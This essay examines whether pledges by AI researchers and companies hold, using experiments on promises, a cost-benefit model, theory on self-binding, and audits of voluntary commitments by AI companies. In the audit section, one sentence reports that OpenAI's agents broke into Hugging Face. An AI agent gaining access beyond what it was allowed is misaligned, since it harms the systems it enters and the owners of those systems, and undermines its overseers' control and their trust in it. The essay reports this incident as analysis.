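*Virginity Pledges Among the Willing* (2008) reports more favourable results. It followed a national sample of 12-to-17-year-olds for three years, also tried to account for earlier differences between the groups, and concluded that pledging seemed to delay sex "among those inclined to pledge". Both studies may be right, since these teenagers were younger and were followed for less time, and a pledge could work for a few years and then stop working.

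People might also stop keeping a pledge because someone else wanted them to make it. Rosenbaum mentions a Californian study in which private resolutions not to have sex were associated with more abstinence among teenagers, but formal pledges were not. This too could be a selection effect, because a private resolution is probably a better sign of what someone already wanted.

### Promises within a group

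Many AI letters concern a shared problem, such as a race that no company can stop alone. In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) studied promises about a shared problem using a laboratory game designed to resemble the Paris climate agreement. Under that agreement, countries announce their own targets and then review each other's progress.

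In the game, 195 German students played in groups of five. Each player had 20 chips, 5 of them worth €0.10 and 15 worth €1, and could keep or contribute them. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each player. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, all five players lost €20. Above 50, the chance of this loss fell steadily, reaching zero if the group contributed all 100.

Each player would end with €24 if all five contributed everything, and with €14.50 if nobody contributed. But each player did best by keeping their chips, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma. The players agreed on a group target, announced how much each would give, and then contributed in two stages. None of the promises was binding. In some versions the players also graded each other before, between or after the contributions, but the grades didn't affect anyone's money.

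In every version of the game, the average pledge was below the target and the average contribution was below the pledge. Grading led players to propose higher targets and therefore pledge more, but it had much less effect on what they gave. Contributions were highest in the version with grades at the end, at about 69 chips compared with 58 without grading, and even this difference might be due to chance. Still, the higher contributions reduced the average risk of the €20 loss from 84% to 62%.

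Players who pledged little reliably gave little, but among those who pledged a lot, some gave a lot and others gave very little. If AI companies behave similarly, their competitors would learn more from a refusal to promise restraint than from a promise.

One or two free riders were usually enough to ruin the result for the group. Groups that contributed at least 75 chips had almost no free riders, while those that contributed 50 or fewer averaged 1.66. The other players saw the low contributions in the first stage and reduced their own in the second.

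The players also graded themselves more generously than they graded each other. At the end, they gave each other an average of 3.6 on the German scale, where 1 is best and 6 is worst, but gave themselves an average of 2.4. This is a reason to be wary of companies' own reports on whether they have kept their commitments.

Players made pledges in every version of the game, so the experiment shows the effect of adding a review but not the effect of the pledge itself. Balliet (2010) combined many experiments on group games and found that people cooperate considerably more if they can communicate, especially face to face. But in a conversation people can ask questions and reassure each other, which they can't do by adding their names to a list.

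### How much of this applies to AI researchers?

| Study | Time between promise and act | What was at stake for each person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotterill, John and Richardson | A few weeks | One book | 0.9 points more giving for the pledge request alone (possibly chance); 1.6 with publicity |
| Zickfeld and colleagues | Within one session | About 24 pence of tax, on average | 3.9 points more tax paid |
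| Barrett and Dannenberg | Within one session | Up to €15.50 in chips, and a €20 loss | Contributions below pledges, with or without review |
| Rosenbaum | Five years | A major part of private life | No clear difference in premarital sex |

The randomised experiments therefore provide very little evidence about large sacrifices. A person may keep a promise that costs 24 pence because breaking it isn't worth the discomfort, but that doesn't show whether they would keep one that meant giving up a senior job. But people may think much harder before promising not to build weapons than before ticking a box in an online game, so the promise could mean more to them.

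The time between promise and act also differs greatly between these studies and the AI pledges. Signatories made the autonomous weapons pledge in 2018, almost eight years before the contracts that tested some of them. Only the studies of teenagers lasted long enough to show much about whether a pledge's effect fades, and a teenager's views probably change more in five years than an established scientist's.

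AI researchers also can't easily deny having signed, because the Future of Life Institute keeps the names of the 2018 signatories on its website, whereas a teenager's pledge is usually known to only a few people. Researchers may keep their promises longer as a result, since a critic can find the pledge years later, as Alex Turner did when he argued that signatories should leave Google. But public scrutiny can influence only signatories whose careers somebody follows.

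The people who sign a pledge may be those it affects least. In the tax game, oaths worked better on men than on women, on average, because women were already more honest and had less room to improve. A researcher who has opposed autonomous weapons for years would probably refuse to build one without having signed anything. A pledge could have a larger effect on someone who signs because colleagues have, and who might otherwise agree to build one.

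Loyalty to colleagues could weaken a pledge. The meta-analysis *Committed Dishonesty* found that people were slightly more dishonest when they felt committed to another person, though the later experiments in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found no such effect. These studies don't show whether an engineer who has signed a pledge would feel more committed to it or to their manager and team.

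The biggest difference between these experiments and AI researchers' pledges is the role of employers. Participants in the experiments decided alone whether to give a book or report an income, whereas an AI researcher can refuse to work on a weapon but usually can't decide whether the company builds it. If a pledge leads 5 of 100 engineers to turn down a military project and the company replaces all five, the pledge has changed the behaviour of 5% of the engineers but done nothing to stop the weapon. A chief executive's promise could change much more, but with so few chief executives, an average effect is little help in predicting what any one of them will do.

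A good study of AI researchers would be difficult but possible. The organisers of a new pledge could choose at random which researchers to invite first and compare them with the rest a few years later. Someone could also match signatories of the 2018 pledge with researchers who had similar jobs and opinions but did not sign, as Rosenbaum did with the teenagers.

The main obstacle would be finding enough people. Researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 55% to 60%, as in the invented example. Work on autonomous weapons is much rarer. If 1% of similar researchers would do such work without a pledge and signing halved that, each group would need about 4,700 people, which is most of the 5,218 names on the 2018 list. Researchers would also need to find out what everyone in both groups had worked on, including those on classified projects.

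## What makes a pledge bind, and what makes it fade?

A signatory has a practical reason to keep a pledge as long as breaking it would hurt them more than keeping it. Many AI pledges require almost no sacrifice when people sign them but a large one years later. The promises that held up best named a definite act, and an outsider could see a breach and had a reason to object. Most of those that faded left the signatory to interpret the promise, or a company to rewrite it. There are too few cases to tell how much each feature contributed.

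### When is a promise worth keeping?

Suppose a signatory keeps a promise as long as *c* < *s* + *p* × *r*, where *c* is what the signatory gives up by keeping it and *s* is the discomfort of breaking it. *p* is the chance that other people notice a breach and attribute it to the signatory, and *r* is what the signatory loses if they do.

The example below is an engineer who has promised not to work on autonomous weapons. The figures are invented and in thousands of dollars, and *s* is what the engineer would pay to avoid the discomfort.

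| Situation | *c* | *s* | *p* | *r* | *s* + *p* × *r* | Promise kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary year | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 100 | 70 | Yes |
| A lucrative weapons project | 90 | 20 | 0.5 | 100 | 70 | No |
| The same project, with a rival ahead | 130 | 20 | 0.5 | 60 | 50 | No |
| A modest project, clear wording | 40 | 20 | 0.5 | 100 | 70 | Yes |
| A modest project, vague wording | 40 | 20 | 0.1 | 100 | 30 | No |
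| A lucrative project, with an outside monitor | 90 | 20 | 0.9 | 100 | 110 | Yes |

In an ordinary year, the engineer gives up very little by keeping the promise. A large bonus raises that amount above 70, and the engineer breaks the promise, although neither the engineer's character nor the wording has changed. A rival's lead makes the promise harder to keep in two ways. The employer presses harder, so the engineer may lose the job by refusing. And if engineers at the rival already do such work, one more engineer doing it attracts less criticism, so *r* falls too.

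Vague wording lowers *p*. The engineer suffers for a breach only if observers see the conduct and agree that it was a breach. If the chance of being seen is 50% and the wording is clear, *p* is 0.5. If the chance that observers would agree is only 20%, *p* is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, and a project worth 40 is enough for the engineer to break the promise. Secrecy also lowers *p*, by reducing the chance of being seen. Vague wording probably lowers *s* too, since people feel less guilty about conduct they can tell themselves the promise doesn't cover.

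The 2018 weapons pledge had both problems by 2026, when its signatories faced a dispute over "support" and contracts for classified networks. Keeping the pledge had also become riskier. IBTimes UK cites a Reuters report that such contracts were worth up to $200 million each, a small sum for Google. The bigger risks to Google of refusing were probably losing future military business and being treated like Anthropic.

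The model leaves out people who would never break their word, and people who never wanted to do what they renounced, for whom *c* is zero and the pledge changes nothing. It also omits open withdrawal, which may make a signatory better off than either keeping a promise or secretly breaking it.

### Tying one's own hands

In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling studied how people stop themselves from later doing what they now want to avoid. For example, someone who knows they will want to watch the late film asks for a hotel room without a television. *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, another of Schelling's articles, adds the method of giving a trusted friend authority over one's calories or cigarettes. Both methods work better than resolving to behave, because the person no longer makes the decision alone at the moment of temptation.

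The social theorist Jon Elster gives a similar list in *Ulysses Revisited*, a chapter of his book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). People bind themselves by removing options, attaching penalties to them, delaying access to them, or avoiding knowledge that they exist. Signing an open letter removes no options and at most adds a penalty for breaking the pledge, if somebody notices.

Schelling also explains why the law is little help. A promise "requires an addressee", and a promise to oneself, which he calls a vow, has no legal standing. If a business owner doesn't repay a loan, the lender will go to court. If someone vows to do twenty push-ups before breakfast, nobody else has an interest in enforcing it. The 2018 pledge is addressed to the public in general, so it is much closer to a vow than to a loan.

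By contrast, the Pentagon has a strong interest in enforcing its 2026 contract with Google. Under the terms reported by The Decoder, Google has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions. So Google did bind itself in Schelling's sense, but by giving up the option to stop lawful uses it disliked.

Even a contract can fail if the person entitled to enforce it goes to work for the party it binds. Turner quotes Demis Hassabis as saying that the terms of Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind barred the use of DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes". The founders had the clearest interest in enforcing this, but the sale made them Google employees. Schelling notes that the person who receives a promise can always release the person who made it. It is not clear from published accounts whether anyone formally released Google, but a release would have been harder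 if an independent trustee had had the right to object.

Elster once saw constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves, but he later doubted that self-binding explains much of politics. A remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip helped change his mind: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thought this too stark but closer to the truth. The remark fits AI researchers' letters rather well, since most of them are petitions for companies or governments to show restraint.

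People have good reasons not to bind themselves too tightly. Schelling imagines someone who has arranged to pay a penalty for smoking and then learns that they are terminally ill and may as well smoke. He also worries that once people have a way to make such promises, employers could demand "voluntary" ones. A laboratory that made signing a safety pledge a condition of employment would collect many signatures that weren't freely given.

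### The AI promises compared

Researchers have made few promises, so the table also covers those by companies and their leaders. It omits petitions, whose signatories promised nothing.

| Promise | Specific? | Does the signatory control the act? | Can outsiders see a breach? | Cost of keeping it | End date | Monitor | In a contract or law? | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
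| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | Mostly not | Rarely | Rarely | Low, then rising | None | None | No | Disputed or untestable |
| Autonomous weapons pledge, 2018 | Partly | Yes, for their own work | Rarely | Low, then high for a few | None | None | No | Disputed for five prominent signatories |
| *Nature Machine Intelligence* boycott, 2018 | Yes | Yes, except with co-authors | Yes, for papers | Low at first | None | None | No | No count |
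| Google's limits on weapons work, 2018 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Rising | None | Staff, informally | No | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Fairly | Yes | Partly | Rising | None | Mainly Anthropic | No | Withdrawn in 2026, with no known breach |
| OpenAI staff's threat to leave, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | High alone, low together | Within days | The board and the press | No | Untested, because the board gave in |
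| OpenAI's release of former staff from exit agreements, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes, through former staff | Low | None | Former staff | Yes | Largely kept |
| Anthropic's two limits on military use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very high | None | The customer and the press | Yes, in its terms for government | Upheld in February 2026 |
| Amodei's promise to admit evaluators, 2026 | Fairly | Yes | Yes, through evaluators | Moderate | None | METR | Partly, in METR's terms of access | Largely kept for one evaluator |
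| Altman's matching promise, 2026 | Fairly | Yes | Yes, through assessors | Moderate | None | Four assessors | Partly, in narrower agreements | Unfulfilled |

The three promises that people largely kept or upheld were all fairly specific and under the signatory's control. Outsiders could also have seen a breach of each, but this is partly an artefact, because nobody can tell that a promise was kept without seeing what the signatory did. All three also appeared at least partly in contracts or agreed terms, though this may be a selection effect, since companies are more willing to write down what they already intend to do.

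Anthropic's two decisions in February 2026 are the most useful comparison because the same leaders made them two days apart. On the 24th the company let its general promise to pause lapse, and on the 26th it refused to give up its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The limits named two uses, and dropping them under a public ultimatum would have been obvious. The promise to pause depended on Anthropic's own judgement of its safeguards, and the company could revise it by publishing a new policy.

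But Anthropic had less at stake in losing a customer, even with the penalties that followed, than in stopping development while competitors continued, which could in time threaten the whole company. Its leaders may also have cared more about the two limits.

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman made almost identical promises at the same time, so neither the wording nor the age of the promises explains why Anthropic delivered more. The features in the table therefore don't fully explain which pledges are kept. Anthropic also started a month earlier, and OpenAI may still catch up.

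The effect of an end date is hard to assess because short promises have less time to fail. A promise with a 10% chance of failing each year has a 90% chance of surviving one year but only a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of surviving eight, the age of the weapons pledge. The OpenAI staff's threat lasted days, but it was also specific, visible and easy to carry out as a group, so its success can't be credited to any one of these features.

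### What two audits found

Monitoring is the feature with the best evidence, because researchers have twice checked a whole list of companies against what they had signed.

In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord in Munich to limit deceptive AI content in elections. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assessed what the companies reported about the accord's eight commitments. They had three chances to report. About 85% gave some information to Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee. Fewer than half sent an update for the accord's website, and 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center.

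Across the three, responding companies addressed about two-thirds of the commitments on average. Only six companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, replied every time. One of the eight commitments was transparency to the public, so a company that reported nothing fell short on at least that one.

The model would predict the higher response to Warner, since ignoring a senator is riskier than ignoring a nonprofit. But Warner also asked first, in May 2024. The Center asked in December, after the American election, for anything the companies had not already reported, and some may have had nothing to add.

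The Center accepted the companies' claims without verifying them, and many would have been hard to verify. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but named no specific steps. Google gave details, including a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund. The accord had no agreed measures of progress and gave outsiders no right to audit, so a company could get credit for signing and then decide how much to disclose.

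The other audit covers the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023 and from nine more over the following year. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each for all 16 companies, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest with 13%.

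The companies' lowest average score, 17%, was for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Eleven of the 16 scored zero, which means only that the team found no public evidence of protection, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. Some may have had good security and good reasons not to disclose it. Other scores were too generous. The average for watermarking and similar measures was 92%, partly because companies that make no images or audio passed automatically.

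The audit also shows how much wording matters. Two of the researchers scored every question separately and at first agreed on only 75.6% of the 480 answers. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements, along with uneven documentation. They call the 75.6% substantial agreement, but two people who each said yes about half the time would agree on half the answers by chance. If two researchers with the same documents disagree on about a quarter of the answers, a company accused of a breach can usually find a reasonable defence.

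The July 2023 text had an even larger gap because it covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company whose models never passed that point had almost nothing to comply with. In September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best.

Neither audit shows that the promises changed what companies did. The first seven signatories of the White House commitments averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. High scores are also weak evidence of how companies behave where they don't document their conduct. OpenAI scored highest, and about a year and a half later its agents broke into Hugging Face.

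Supporters told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that voluntary commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation. That is a fair defence of making such promises quickly, but it doesn't explain why the companies promised public reports on their models and not on how they were carrying out the commitments, when a single sentence could have added that duty.

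### Should people fix their limits in advance?

Hassabis thought it unrealistic to settle firm principles years ahead, since "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". *Why I Left Google DeepMind* quotes his interview for *The Infinity Machine*, a book on DeepMind, about the company's failed attempt to win a semi-independent structure inside Google. He thought a governance board would probably also fail "when it came to the crunch". So he tried to earn the trust of Google's leaders, so that he would have a say when a safety issue arose.

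Turner answers that the point of a principle is to stop people from talking themselves out of it later. He thinks a person at the table faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and worse incentives, because they own shares, feel warmly towards their colleagues and identify with the company. Google's staff also heard a version of Hassabis's argument. IBTimes UK reports that Sofia Liguori, then an engineer at DeepMind, said the company had encouraged them to trust its leaders, "but it's all left very broad".

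William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, argues in a 2024 essay that people in a race need principles because their judgement is unreliable. He imagines joining the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler from getting an atomic bomb first, and failing to leave once that danger had passed. He therefore thinks anyone in a race should write down in advance when they would stop, such as once they have a comfortable lead. He also thinks someone who can no longer uphold their principles should usually leave, as he did.

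Some of Saunders's principles still leave a lot to judgement. He would allow a serious risk to others only with "overwhelming evidence of net benefit", and suggests that benefits perhaps ten times the costs might be enough. A chief executive who wanted to release a model could probably produce such an estimate. Saunders sees this problem and wants independent reviewers, and people with no financial interest, to take part in the decision.

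The weapons pledge partly supports Hassabis, since its drafters did not foresee that general-purpose models would create the hard cases. But its central rule, that a machine should not decide to kill a person, doesn't look misplaced eight years later. The pledge's history is therefore a reason to revise the details of such rules regularly, though only weak grounds for having none.

Fixed limits have a mixed record. Anthropic's two limits survived severe pressure, but its promise to pause and Google's 2018 limits did not. Google's limits had some effect while they lasted, and because they were written down, the public could see their removal as a warning 14 months before the Pentagon contract.

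Influence from inside a company is harder to judge because outsiders seldom see it. Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest after an ethics review is some evidence that it works. The Pentagon contract has no binding limits, which is strong evidence against it, although the terms might have been worse without people like Hassabis.

Saunders's experience suggests that the two approaches can work together. OpenAI's first draft of its framework for dangerous capabilities did not rule out releasing a model that the company knew posed a "Critical" risk, and a senior executive asked whether the company might want to release one. Saunders and several others objected, and OpenAI then committed not to release such models unless it could reduce the risk. Many or all of those who objected have since left and can no longer influence meetings, but the commitment they won was in writing. Even so,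 the chief executive remained the main judge of whether a model was safe enough.

Turner's proposal to Google also combined the two. A seven-person board, including two members from the cloud business that sells to the military, would have advised on contracts. Google's leaders could have overruled the board, but the AI staff would have learned of it in a yearly report. The board and the chief scientist could have dropped a limit once Congress passed a substantial law on the same subject. Hassabis's objection to lines drawn years ahead is much weaker against this proposal, because the limits could change through a visible procedure.

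### Can a pledge succeed if some signatories break it?

Max Tegmark wanted the 2018 pledge to attach a stigma to autonomous weapons. A stigma would also affect people who never signed, so the pledge could succeed even if some signatories defected. In the model, *s* is zero for a non-signatory, who has no pledge to break. With *p* at 0.5, increasing *r* from 10 to 60 would raise the price at which that person agrees to build a weapon from 5 to 30. Because non-signatories far outnumber signatories, this effect could matter more than whether every signatory keeps the pledge.

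There are some signs of a stigma. The Pentagon has denied that it wants such weapons, and Google's contract includes a non-binding clause about them, which suggests that neither wanted to be seen endorsing them. But the pledge may not be the reason, since campaigners, diplomats and films had been warning about killer robots for years. And a stigma that leads only to non-binding language does little to stop anyone from building the weapons.

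Defection by prominent signatories also does damage out of proportion to their number. Turner argues that when people sign a pledge and then stay at a company that does roughly what they renounced, others learn to discount their next promise. The head of a leading laboratory might weaken the stigma by defecting, while a few unknown defectors would hardly affect it.

### A pledge that outsiders could check

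A checkable pledge needs five parts:

- A named act, so that observers can agree on what would be a breach.
- A trigger, meaning an event that outsiders can see and that requires the signatory to do something by a deadline.
- A review date, so that signatories can correct a badly drawn line without quietly ignoring it.
- A public report on whether the signatory kept the promise, which the companies in neither audit had to make. Wang and colleagues suggest one six months after signing.
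- A duty to explain or withdraw, so that silence is itself a breach.

Here is how the self-binding part of the 2018 weapons pledge might look with these parts. It is an illustration, which nobody has proposed or signed:

> 1. I will not design, train, adapt or test any system for a weapon that selects and attacks people without a person approving each attack.
> 2. If my employer agrees to supply AI that I work on to a military customer without a binding ban on its use in such weapons, then within 90 days I will stop working on it, publish my reasons for continuing, or withdraw from this pledge.
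> 3. Each January I will state publicly whether I have kept this pledge, and whether secrecy rules prevent a full answer.
> 4. This pledge lasts five years, after which I will renew it, revise it or let it lapse. I may withdraw earlier by publishing a dated notice.
> 5. The organisers will publish every report and withdrawal, and the name of anyone who misses a deadline.

A drafter in 2018 might well have left out the second clause, which is easier to think of in hindsight. But the organisers could have added it at the first review, which would have fallen in 2023, after ChatGPT had made general-purpose models famous. If Hassabis, Shane Legg and Jeff Dean had renewed on those terms, each would have had to give a public explanation by late July 2026. A published defence of the narrow reading of "support" would have been enough, so none of them would have had to resign.

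The redraft would still do little about classified work, where a signatory could lie in the annual report with little risk of exposure. A stronger version could have signatories deposit money with a third party and lose it if an independent panel found a breach, much as Schelling suggests for bets about smoking. The Brennan Center wants signatories of future election accords to pay into a common fund for independent audits. Either addition would make the pledge more binding but less attractive to sign.

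Even the plain redraft would probably lose most of the 5,218 signatures. Nobody has tested this, but many people who will add their name to a web page won't file a report every January. Employees of military suppliers would risk a public argument with their employer, and an organisation such as Google DeepMind would need its own version, which its parent company might not let it sign. If one in ten signatories stayed, about 520 names would remain. One person spending half an hour on each annual report could check those in about seven weeks, but would need well over a year for all 5,218.

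A list of 520 names would also stigmatise the weapons less than one of 5,218. The organisers could avoid much of this loss by keeping two lists, one for everyone who wants governments to ban the weapons and a shorter one for people willing to make the promise and report on it.
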